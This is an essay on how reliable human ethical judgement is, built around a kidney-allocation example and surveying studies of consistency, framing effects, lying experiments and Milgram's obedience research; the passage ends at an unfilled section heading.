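# Whether Humans Make Good Ethical Decisions, and How Anyone Could Tell

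## What a good ethical decision is and why it is hard to check

Moral philosophers and psychologists have long asked how well people tell right from wrong. The question matters in practice because hospitals take hard cases to ethics committees, and researchers who test the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often use human answers as the ground truth (the answers a test treats as correct). Both practices assume that people are generally good at ethical decisions. There is no agreed list of right answers to check this assumption against, so the evidence has to come from experiments, behaviour, history and the opinions of other people.

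Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who match it. Ruth is 61 and has spent five years on dialysis. Daniel is 29, joined the waiting list eight months ago, and would probably get twice as many years from it as Ruth would. The kidney will be unusable after tomorrow. Real transplant systems settle most such choices by rules and points, but in this case one doctor has to choose, and she chooses Ruth. Did she choose well?

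### Judgement, decision and conduct

The doctor's belief about who ought to get the kidney is an ethical judgement, a belief about what is right, wrong, permissible or better in a case. Her ethical decision is her choice of what to do when ethical considerations bear on that choice, and it can differ from her judgement. She may think that Ruth has the stronger claim and still choose Daniel because his family is loud and she is tired. Her conduct is what she actually does, which can differ from her decision. She may decide on Ruth at six o'clock, take a call from the hospital director at seven, and sign the organ over to Daniel at eight.

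Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, takes up the philosopher Julia Driver's distinction between people who are adept at reaching correct moral judgements, people who act well more often than others do, and people with insight into the nature of morality. Similarly, a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are each a kind of language expert, and none of them needs the others' skills. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, made the related point in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that nobody doubts the medical expertise of doctors who smoke outside the hospital. If our doctor gives in to the director, she has acted badly by her own standard, but her view of Ruth's claim may still have been sound.

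### Right answers, good reasons, reasonable answers

Suppose Ruth was the right choice. The doctor might have chosen her by weighing five years of dialysis against Daniel's likely extra years, or because Ruth reminds her of an aunt. Someone who scores only the choice would rate the doctor equally well in both cases, but only the first way of deciding can be relied on when the next kidney arrives.

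Philosophers call this the difference between moral performance (giving morally acceptable answers, for whatever reason) and moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes how the philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities apply the distinction to AI systems. "You can perform well but not understand," May told the site. The article uses organ allocation as its example of a job where people would want proof of competence first, since competence is the best evidence that good answers will continue in untested cases.

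A test of whether someone makes good ethical decisions has to vary the details of a case and check which ones change the answer. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. In the kidney case, swapping the patients' names should not change the decision. If Daniel had a brother ready to donate, that probably should count for something, but a doctor who was thinking about her aunt would not notice.

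The term "moral competence" has no settled definition. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which leaves open why the person does so. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gives an account closer to May's, in which a competent agent identifies moral reasons, understands them and responds to them.

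A verdict can also be reasonable without being right. A second doctor, just as careful and with the same files, might choose Daniel, reasoning that the kidney would do more good in him. If the question has one right answer, one of the doctors is mistaken, though neither was careless. An assessor could ask only whether each verdict was reasonable and fitted that doctor's other judgements, rather than which was right. This standard is more modest and probably easier to apply, but somebody still has to judge which answers are reasonable, and a whole profession can find an answer reasonable that later turns out to be wrong.

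### Two meanings of "reliable"

Calling the doctor reliable might mean that she is consistent, giving the same judgement when nothing morally relevant has changed. It might also mean that she is accurate, which depends on how often her judgements are right, assuming the questions have right answers. A doctor who always favours the better-educated patient can be consistent without being accurate, just like a kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to everything.

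Inconsistency limits how accurate a person can be, but being consistent does not make her accurate. Suppose that over a year someone puts the question of Ruth and Daniel to the doctor ten times, disguised well enough that she does not recognise it, and she names Ruth seven times and Daniel three. If one of the patients really has the better claim, she was right either 70% or 30% of the time, so her accuracy is at most 70% whichever patient it is. More generally, if a person gives her more common answer to a two-way question in a share *p* of the trials, her accuracy cannot be higher than *p*. (If the two claims are exactly equal, she was wrong every time she called one of them stronger.) Had the doctor named Ruth all ten times, her accuracy could be 100% or zero.

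Even a test of consistency requires some ethical judgement. If Daniel becomes a father before the doctor is asked a second time, and she then switches to him, whether she is being inconsistent depends on whether parenthood ought to count, which is an ethical question. A test can get around this by changing only what almost everyone agrees should make no difference, such as which patient the description mentions first. If such a change in wording or order shifts the judgement, psychologists call this a framing effect.

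### What the forecaster has and the doctor lacks

A weather forecaster's judgment is easier to check than the doctor's. If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them, and anyone can keep count without knowing meteorology. McGrath's own example is a phone app that predicts rain within half an hour. The user can check the prediction by looking outside, without consulting a second app. She told Pierson and Gibert that much the same is true of cobblers, who may have rival theories of shoemaking, but whose customers can tell which shoes are comfortable and last.

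Rain and shoes provide an independent check, a way to find out whether a judgement was right without making the same kind of judgement again. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) quotes McGrath's published definition, which adds that the check must be "one not itself subject to significant controversy". It is hard to think of such a check for the kidney decision. A year later Ruth is off dialysis and well, which is good evidence that the operation worked. But whether she had the better claim depends on whether years of waiting outweigh years of life to come, which is the question the doctor faced in the first place. An outsider who reviews the choice and agrees with it has made the same kind of judgement again, so their agreement isn't an independent check.

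McGrath thinks ethical judgments are harder to check than weather forecasts, but only as a matter of degree. She suggests that unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice, and that if moral theorists made a breakthrough and all came to agree, people might think they could tell who the experts were. Neither helps much here. A decision about a single kidney does not cause unrest, and unrest can follow a just reform as well as an unjust law.

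The philosopher Robert Cummins thought that without an independent check, intuitions about cases can't be used as evidence in philosophy. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out Cummins's argument, which starts from Galileo. Critics suspected that the mountains Galileo saw on the moon were flaws in his telescope, and the proper reply was to point it at something whose size and distance they already knew. Cummins argued that we can check intuitions this way only if we already have a finished theory of the subject to supply the answers, and in that case we don't need the intuitions.

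Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail the same test. An eye specialist relies on her own vision when she checks a patient's with a chart, whoever checks hers relies on theirs, and so on. Yet people are right to trust their eyes. One can object that people also check sight against touch and hearing, while ethical judgement has no second sense to back it up. Irikefe answers that those senses need certifying too. That is true, but they work in different ways, and it would be a strange coincidence if they were all faulty and still agreed. The comparison with eyesight therefore shows that Cummins asked for too much, but not that ethical judgement is as well supported as sight.

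Irikefe recommends a partial calibration, an idea adapted from the philosopher Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues. It starts with easy, everyday cases in which people's judgement is trustworthy, argues that people use the same ability in harder cases, and extends the trust to those. Our doctor would do well on the easy cases; she would not, for example, sell the kidney to the highest bidder. Cholbi thinks that moral knowledge at this level is widespread, and that few people are unaware of the presumptions against deceiving or injuring others. But he also points out that people seek moral experts in precisely the cases where the basic judgements are in dispute. Ruth and Daniel make a hard case because waiting time and expected benefit, each a good reason taken alone, favour different patients, and easy cases may never test how someone handles such a conflict. Galileo faced a similar problem.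 He could test his telescope on towers, but his opponent Martin Horky could still say that things in the sky might be different.

### What "right" could mean

The word "right" is still undefined, and philosophers disagree about it. Their disagreement matters here because each view implies a different answer to what would count as a mistake by the doctor.

Moral realists think there is a fact of the matter. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, breaks the position into four claims: moral language should be read literally, moral claims express beliefs, at least some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on anyone's mind or language. If Ruth has the better claim, that would then be a fact, much as her blood group is, and the doctor would be mistaken to believe otherwise, even if every other doctor in the world agreed with her.

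On ideal-observer views, the right choice is the one that a fully informed, impartial and level-headed observer would approve. The doctor chooses wrongly if such an observer would have picked Daniel, and the likely causes are shortcomings the observer doesn't have, such as ignorance, haste or favouritism.

Constructivists hold that the right answer depends on a procedure of reasoning. One procedure, which comes from Kant, is to ask whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle. In the podcast, Gibert gives the example of breaking promises whenever it is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe promises and nobody could make one. A doctor who secretly moves her friends up the waiting list faces a similar problem, because if every doctor did the same, moving up the list would soon be pointless. On this view, people make mistakes when they fail to carry out the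 procedure properly. McGrath stresses that constructivists do not accept that anything goes, since a person "could definitely get it wrong".

Relativists hold that what is right depends on an individual's values or a culture's moral code. Two doctors whose societies rank youth and waiting time differently could disagree about Ruth without either being wrong, though each could still misapply her own society's code. A relativist writing an answer key for an ethics test would have to say whose code it followed.

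Expressivists think a moral judgement fundamentally expresses an attitude, or something like a plan, rather than a belief about how things are. On the early version, emotivism, saying "giving it to Daniel was wrong" is roughly like booing the act. McGrath says emotivism died out because it could not make sense of moral argument. Later expressivists can make more sense of moral talk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* entry, they can adopt a deflationary idea of truth, on which calling a claim true adds little to asserting it. They can then speak of justified and even "true" moral beliefs without implying that these represent a moral reality. The doctor can still go wrong by basing her plan on false information or by holding plans she cannot carry out together.

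Some errors count as errors whichever view is correct. Suppose the doctor passed over Daniel because of an infection recorded in a different Daniel's file. A realist and an expressivist would both want her to reconsider. They would also want an explanation if she had insisted last month, about another pair of patients, that waiting time should count for nothing, and had not changed her mind since.

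Sherman uses errors of this kind to challenge McGrath. He argues that even without an independent check, we can have reason to discount a judgement that rests on fallacious arguments or plainly false beliefs. McGrath herself came to accept that a financial interest can give such a reason. If Ruth's brother had paid for the ward's new scanner, it would be fair to question the choice of Ruth. The evidence that money distorts moral judgement is indirect. Money distorts judgement in fields where a check does exist, and there is no obvious reason why ethics would be different. Finding faults like these can discredit a judgement, but the judgement may still be wrong if we find none. Two doctors with the right files, steady principles and no stake in the outcome may still disagree, one choosing Ruth and the other Daniel.

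### What one could find out about the doctor

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a long survey on an effective-altruism forum, separates direct evidence, which comes from experiments on people's judgements, from indirect evidence about where human moral faculties come from and how they work. Someone who wanted to know about this one doctor would have several things to try:

- Ask her again in a month. Researchers have done this with kidney cases much like hers. It measures her consistency, and so at most the ceiling on her accuracy.
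- Reword the case, or put Daniel first, and see whether her answer moves.
- Watch what she does when a real kidney arrives and the director calls. This is evidence about her conduct, and about her judgement only at one remove.
- Wait for the results. They will reveal whether she was right about the medicine, and perhaps something about the ethics, if one can agree on which results matter.
- Ask other people, either a large number of them or a few who have thought about it for a long time. Their agreement carries more weight if they did not all learn their ethics from the same source.
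- Ask someone wise, a person with what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom: the ability to see what matters in a particular case, weigh it well and act on it. The catch is in finding such a person, because those who need a moral expert seem to lack the knowledge to recognise one, a difficulty known as the credentials problem.

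## Whether people give the same answer twice and ignore what should not matter

If the doctor chooses Ruth on Monday and Daniel on Thursday from the same two files, and one of them really has the better claim, she was wrong on one of those days. Researchers can therefore count such errors without knowing the right answer. They have done so by asking people the same question again some days later, and by changing its wording or order in ways that should make no difference.

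### The error that a change of answer proves

Suppose someone answers 100 yes/no questions and answers them again a week later, and each question has one right answer that doesn't change in between. If she reverses herself on 20 questions, she was right once and wrong once on each, which makes 20 errors. She may also have been wrong both times on some of the other 80, so at least 20 of her 200 answers, or 10%, were wrong. In general, if a person's two answers differ on a share *d* of the questions, her error rate over the two rounds is at least *d*/2.

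The same count gives an upper limit. If she was wrong on all 80 of the questions where she gave the same answer twice, 180 of her 200 answers were wrong. Someone who reverses on 20% of questions could therefore have any error rate from 10% to 90%, and someone who never reverses could have any error rate from zero to 100%.

Her reason for changing her mind doesn't affect this count. Even if she spent the week reading and replaced 20 wrong answers with 20 right ones, the wrong ones still belong to her average. But the reason does affect which answers to believe now. Her latest answers deserve more trust than her first if she changed them because she learned something, but neither set deserves more trust if she goes back and forth for no reason.

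Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence of bad judgment when the options are equal or nearly equal. If Ruth's and Daniel's claims to a kidney are exactly equal, a doctor who picks Ruth once and Daniel once, without calling either claim stronger, has made no mistake. If the claims are almost equal, one of her choices was a mistake, but a small one. In an error rate, it counts the same as giving the kidney to someone whose body would reject it. A study of consistency is therefore much more informative if it also measures how close people found each case.

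### Asking again after a week

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used sacrificial dilemmas, invented cases in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can redirect poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The participants, nearly all British, rated six such acts three times, 6 to 8 days apart, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 as "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round to make the cases harder to recognise. They analysed ratings from 288 people for the first two rounds and 241 for the third.

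An average of 14% of participants reversed their answer between the first two rounds, moving from one side of the midpoint to the other, and 12% did so between the second and third. In the first interval, the surgeon case had the fewest reversals (8%) and the gas leak the most (20%). About another 11% of answers moved onto or off "neither". The average reversal covered 3.6 points on a scale that is six points from end to end, so most were not small shifts around the middle. The overall correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Erik Helzer and colleagues had found the same figure in 2017.

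Between the first two rounds, 46% of participants did not reverse their answer on any of the six dilemmas. This is weak evidence that they are steadier than the rest. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% would still have no reversals. The pattern looks more like many people reversing occasionally than a few reversing constantly.

The changes in people's answers mostly did not last, which suggests that people had not thought the dilemmas over and settled on better answers. People who reversed their answer to a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again before the third. Participants who scored high on Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's questionnaire on open-minded thinking were no more likely to change their answers. Only 19% of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking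 or talking about the cases.

The participants may still have had good reasons for changing their answers. As the two philosophers acknowledge, people are often poor at reporting why they changed their minds. A participant who finds the gas leak a very close call might also think seriously each time and still answer differently, struck first by the five deaths and then by the act of killing the one. The researchers did not ask people how sure they were, so we cannot tell from the study which participants were like this and which were careless.

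### Ten sessions with the same kidney patients

Kidney cases allow a better look at near-ties, because researchers can control how similar the patients are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two such studies online. They did so because developers of AI tools for allocating scarce resources usually ask people for their moral preferences only once. Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney.

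In the larger study, the researchers described each patient by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their years on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, shuffling the order of the features and which patient appeared on which side of the screen. Three of these pairs had an obvious winner and three were difficult. In one of the difficult pairs, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one. But B had waited seven years and could work 30 hours a week, while A had waited five years and could work ten hours. About 63% of answers favoured A.

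Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a participant's answers to a pair that matched the answer she gave more often. Stability was at least 99% on the obvious pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three difficult pairs in the larger study.

These percentages are not comparable with the reversal rates from the dilemmas. Someone who picks A in eight sessions out of ten departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers, drawn at random, will differ 36% of the time. The kidney participants were therefore less consistent than "12% to 14%" suggests when compared with the 14% reversal rate in the dilemma study. As with the doctor's seven answers for Ruth and three for Daniel, the share of unusual answers is itself the minimum error rate, so it does not need to be halved as a reversal rate does.

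The samples were small. One study analyzed 19 of its 30 recruits and the other 52 of its 82, because the rest did not answer enough questions. The people who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left, which would make answers look more stable than they are in general. Even so, only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Haste does not seem to explain the changes. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. On one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each feature, then used those weights to score every patient. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable her answers tended to be. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a participant who is indifferent between two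 patients may pick differently on different days and still be following one consistent policy, although the patients themselves will care which of them is picked.

In a further analysis with less encouraging results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than models of two different people, which agreed 73% to 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement between a person's two sessions comes from the method, since simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule still agreed with themselves only 88% of the time.

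Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. This time they graded the repeated pairs by difficulty. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, the features split four against four. The average share of answers that went against a participant's usual choice ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for pairs with more trade-offs.

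Keswani and colleagues asked whether people were changing their views or just answering noisily, and found signs of both. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. Others kept shifting weight from one feature to another. The researchers concluded that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not show why a person changed, and that future studies will have to collect people's reasons as well.

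### Many judges, one file

Researchers can also give many people the same case. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States to set sentences from identical case files. In an extortion case, the harshest judge gave 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient gave three years and no fine.

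The *d*/2 rule also applies to quantities like years in prison. These two judges' sentences were 17 years apart, so whatever the right sentence was, they missed it by at least eight and a half years on average. This assumes that the right sentence does not depend on which judge hears the case. A defendant would surely expect that, but the law at the time let judges choose within wide limits, and a judge who wants to deter others will pick a different number from one who wants to reform the offender. Disparity between judges also doesn't show that any of them is inconsistent, since each might give exactly the same sentence if the file came back a month later.

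Comparing different people's answers can reveal much more error than asking each person the same question repeatedly. On one of the difficult kidney pairs, participants were 86% stable on average, which puts the minimum error at 14%. But all participants' answers together split 53% to 47%, so if one of the two patients had the better claim, at least 47% of the answers were wrong. This higher minimum depends on the assumption that the same answer is right for everybody, which a relativist would reject.

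### Changing the words or the order

In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the safe programme would save 200 people, and 72% favoured it over a gamble. Another group read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% favoured it over the same gamble.

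*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to measure the size of such effects in moral judgement generally. Each experiment compared a positive wording, such as lives saved, with a negative one, such as lives lost. When different groups read the two wordings, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. (Here *d* is Cohen's *d*, a difference measured in standard deviations, not the share of reversals above.) An effect of this size would turn an even split under one wording into a split of roughly 69 to 31 under the other.

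The true effect is probably smaller. Small experiments with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and suspiciously many published results lay right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues added estimates of the results that appeared to be missing, the average effect fell to 0.22, which would still turn an even split into about 59 to 41. That figure is also imprecise, because the missing results had to be estimated.

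Some critics doubt that the wordings are equivalent. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would give her a good reason to prefer the safe programme in that version. McDonald and colleagues reply that this has to be argued case by case. Where it is true, people are responding sensibly to what they were told, and the experiment is not evidence of error.

Changes of order are harder to explain away. Demaree-Cotton (2014) collected results of this kind in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, including an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which participants read about a man who sells a car and lies about a defect. In one version the buyer is a stranger, and in the other she is a friend. Of the participants who read the stranger version first and the friend version later, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared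 with only 66% of those who read them in the reverse order.

The order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgments of some cases but not others. Many of the experiments use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. In one experiment, 94% of people found switching acceptable if they read this case first, but only 78% did if they had just read about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The share who found pushing the man acceptable was nearly the same in both orders, at 46% and 48%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that expertise in philosophy reduces such effects.

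The evidence for other reported influences has turned out to be weak. Psychologists had claimed that people judge wrongdoing differently when the room smells bad or when they have just washed their hands. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found such effects to be weaker than many moral psychologists claim. In 2014, David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated two of the best-known cleanliness experiments with larger samples and found no effect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention smells, tiredness and alcohol as possible causes of the reversals in their dilemma study, but they also cite contrary research for each.

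### How many people change their answer

Most framing experiments show each version to a different group, so they measure the net shift between groups but not how many people would have answered differently. In the car experiment the net shift was 22 percentage points. If the order only ever pushes people in one direction, 22% of them would have changed their answer. The figure is higher if some people would have moved the other way, because their changes partly cancel out the rest. In the extreme case, everyone who saw no difference in one order (12%) or the other (34%) would have seen one if the order had been reversed, so 46% would have changed their answer. The data fit any figure from 22% to 46%. For the same reason, the steady overall opinion on the footbridge case does not prove that individuals' answers were steady.

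To find out whether wording changes a person's answer, researchers have to give both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence that some moral judgements are unreliable. They wrote that all earlier work on moral framing had compared separate groups, but McDonald and colleagues counted 19 articles that had not. Participants who recognise the second version can make their answers match, so this design may miss some of the people whom the wording would otherwise have swayed.

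### From framing effects to unreliability

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, the Duke University philosopher who co-wrote several of these studies, has built an argument on framing effects. It concerns moral intuitions, by which he means moral beliefs that people do not infer from anything else, such as the belief that it would be wrong to push the man. Demaree-Cotton sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

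1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions are not justified unless some inference supports them.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are not reliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances moral intuitions are not justified without support from an inference.

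The conclusion allows that moral beliefs can be justified, but a person could no longer defend one by saying that she just sees that it is true.

Demaree-Cotton objects to the second step. A framing effect can be real but too small to matter, so Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that it is likely enough to decide what a person believes. In the experiments Demaree-Cotton collected, the average difference between two versions was about 20 percentage points, which she took to mean that about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. The largest shift, 40 points, came from a study with only 25 people in each order. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% probability of error. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is enough to give intuitions at least some initial justification.

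McDonald and colleagues replied that she had left out many published studies, and that a difference between groups does not show how likely a particular person's judgement is to change. The second criticism is right, as the car experiment shows. Her 80% is the largest share of judgements that could have stayed the same, and the true share may be much lower.

Demaree-Cotton's 80% measures consistency, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% is a rate of error. If 20% of judgements change with the frame, the average error is at least 10% by the *d*/2 rule and could be as high as 90%, so Demaree-Cotton cannot conclude that the intuitions are 80% accurate. But Sinnott-Armstrong would need 90% of judgements to reverse to prove a 45% error rate from framing alone. Even the 50-point swing in the disease problem proves only a 25% error rate, and Demaree-Cotton excludes that experiment because it asked people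 what they preferred, not what was right.

She also argues that the experiments exaggerate the problem because they use strange and difficult cases. Research outside ethics suggests that framing effects shrink when people hold strong attitudes, as they do about abortion. The kidney studies partly support her, since people almost never changed their answers on the obvious pairs. So do five longitudinal studies of attitudes to 19 topics (Luttrell and Togans, 2021). Attitudes tended to be more stable the more people saw them as moral, even after the researchers accounted for how certain people were and how important they found the topic.

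Other findings count against her view. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis that Sinnott-Armstrong supervised, compared sacrificial dilemmas with two standard questionnaires about morality. Judgements of all three kinds were about equally stable, whereas judgements about the dilemmas should have been less stable if the dilemmas alone caused the instability. McDonald and colleagues also found that framing effects were nearly as large in scenarios where no lives were at risk (0.43) as in those where lives were (0.51).

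Even if the effects occur only in hard cases, they would still matter in hospitals, because those are the cases that ethics committees meet to discuss. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong add that people should demand more reliability when the stakes are higher, just as an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard.

### What the numbers support

The table gives the lowest average error rate consistent with each result, assuming every question has one right answer and the change in wording or order makes no moral difference.

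| Result | How much answers changed | Average error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong) | 14% reversed, then 12% | 7%, then 6% |
| Obvious kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues) | 1% or less against own usual answer | close to zero |
| Difficult kidney pairs, larger study (Boerstler and colleagues) | 12–14% against own usual answer | 12–14% |
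| Kidney pairs of graded difficulty (Keswani and colleagues) | 6–20% against own usual answer | 6–20% |
| Positive and negative wording, corrected for missing studies (McDonald and colleagues) | about 9 points, from an even split | 4–5% |
| Order and wording effects, average (Demaree-Cotton) | about 20 points | 10% |

These minimums cannot be added together, because a passing influence, such as a conversation that morning, may cause some of the reversals from one week to the next. They are also not estimates of how often people are wrong, since none of these experiments would detect a bias that never varies.

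The evidence is also narrow because it comes mostly from volunteers judging invented cases with nothing at stake, and because Sinnott-Armstrong was involved in most of the repetition studies, although Helzer's result agrees with his. Doctors who allocate real kidneys might be more consistent than these volunteers, or less consistent because of pressure from relatives and directors.

Within these limits, the numbers support the modest claim that a single answer on a contested case is a poor guide to what even the person who gave it will think next week. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on matters as grave as who gets a kidney should not rest on studies that ask people only once. The doctor must decide by tomorrow and cannot wait to see whether she still prefers Ruth, but a hospital writing rules for future cases can ask its doctors again.

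## Whether people act on their own moral standards

Suppose the doctor judges that Ruth should have the kidney, then assigns it to Daniel because the hospital director called. Either her judgment or her action was wrong, and we can know this without knowing which patient had the better claim. People who break a standard they accept have erred by that standard, so comparing what they do with what they accept can reveal errors even where there is no ground truth.

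A test of whether people act on their own moral standards only works if they hold the standard being tested. Someone who thinks giving blood is admirable but not required hasn't broken their own standard by staying at home. Researchers rarely ask participants what they think is right before tempting them. They usually pick something nearly everyone condemns, such as lying for money or hurting a stranger, and assume the participants condemn it too.

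### Lying about a die roll

In a design that economists Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi published in 2013, participants roll a die in private and report the number, and higher numbers generally pay more. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a large honest group should average about 3.5, so researchers can measure how far a group's average exceeds that.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. It put the reports on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reporting and 1 is the highest payoff anyone could claim. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. On a die that pays a dollar per spot, this would be an average claim of about $4.09, compared with $3.50 if everyone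 were honest and $6 if everyone claimed the maximum. Larger stakes made little difference, even when a lie could earn $50.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed many of the same experiments but also estimated how many people lied. For die rolls, it used only reports of the lowest number, because nobody has a reason to report that number falsely. About 17% of people should roll a 1, so if only 8% report one, roughly half of those who rolled it must have claimed something better. Calculated this way, the average share of liars in die-roll tasks was 52%. That is probably too high for participants as a whole, since those who rolled a 1 had the most to gain from lying. The average was 30% in coin-flip tasks, where only one side pays. In games where participants could earn more by misleading another participant, 51% of the messages they sent were false.

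The participants gave up most of the money even though half of them lied, because many liars did not claim the maximum. If half of the participants had claimed the top payoff whatever they rolled, the average on Abeler and colleagues' scale would have been 0.5. In almost all the experiments with six outcomes, people reported the second-highest one more often than would happen by chance. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 5 seems to want the money and also to look honest, perhaps to herself.

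Abeler and colleagues tested explanations like this in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. When they raised the share of winning draws from 10% to 60%, so that a claim to have won looked less suspicious, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. People also lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. The only two explanations that fit all the results combined a wish to be seen as honest with a wish to be honest. People can want to look honest without believing that lying is wrong, but evidence that they also want to be honest makes it more likely that many of the liars were breaking their own standard.

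Some published research on dishonesty is unreliable. In 2021, a leading journal retracted a famous paper claiming that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top rather than the bottom, because one of its experiments contained fabricated data. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, checked 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had used. He estimated that exact repetitions would succeed only 38% of the time, and judged the results of 11 of 61 articles too good to be true. The tests were of researchers' hypotheses, so his findings mainly cast doubt on claims about what makes people cheat more or less. Estimates of how much people cheat on average are probably more reliable, though Gerlach and colleagues also found signs that the published results were a biased selection.

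The estimates of how many people lie have other weaknesses. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn pointed out in *Meaningless Means #3* (2023), on the research-methods blog Data Colada, that one "100% liars" result depended on what only about four people would have been expected to report. They also noted that 48 of the coin-flip results came from a single paper in which the prize was a chocolate, and that counting that paper once would raise the coin-flip rate from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues acknowledged some errors and recalculated the rates as 50% for dice and 30% for coins. But the bloggers' main complaint was that no correction can make such an average meaningful, because it depends on how often researchers happened to test economics students, nuns, or people who didn't want a chocolate. They are right that 50% is not humanity's dishonesty rate, but the data still show that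 a substantial number of people lie when nobody can catch them, and that few groups take everything they could.

### Orders to hurt a stranger

The best-known evidence of people doing what they would condemn comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 out of 40 volunteers (65%) went up to 450 volts. Milgram also described the procedure to 110 people, including 39 psychiatrists, and asked what they would do themselves. All of them said they would stop at some point.

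Later research in Milgram's archive made the 65% figure harder to interpret. Gina Perry, Augustine Brannigan and colleagues (2020) studied an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, which examined whether volunteers who believed the man was in pain gave weaker shocks. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed it gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. In Milgram's own follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and another 24% had some doubts but thought they probably were. The 65% figure therefore probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger when told to.

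The questionnaire is not conclusive either. Volunteers filled it in after learning the truth, when a man who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and found that 70% of participants were prepared to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in a similar version of Milgram's. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) reported that 72 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches, which also stopped far short of 450 volts. Both repetitions confirm that most people will go along with the early stages, but they ended too soon to show how many would go to the end, and they relied on the same kind of deception.

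### Lost wallets and street fights

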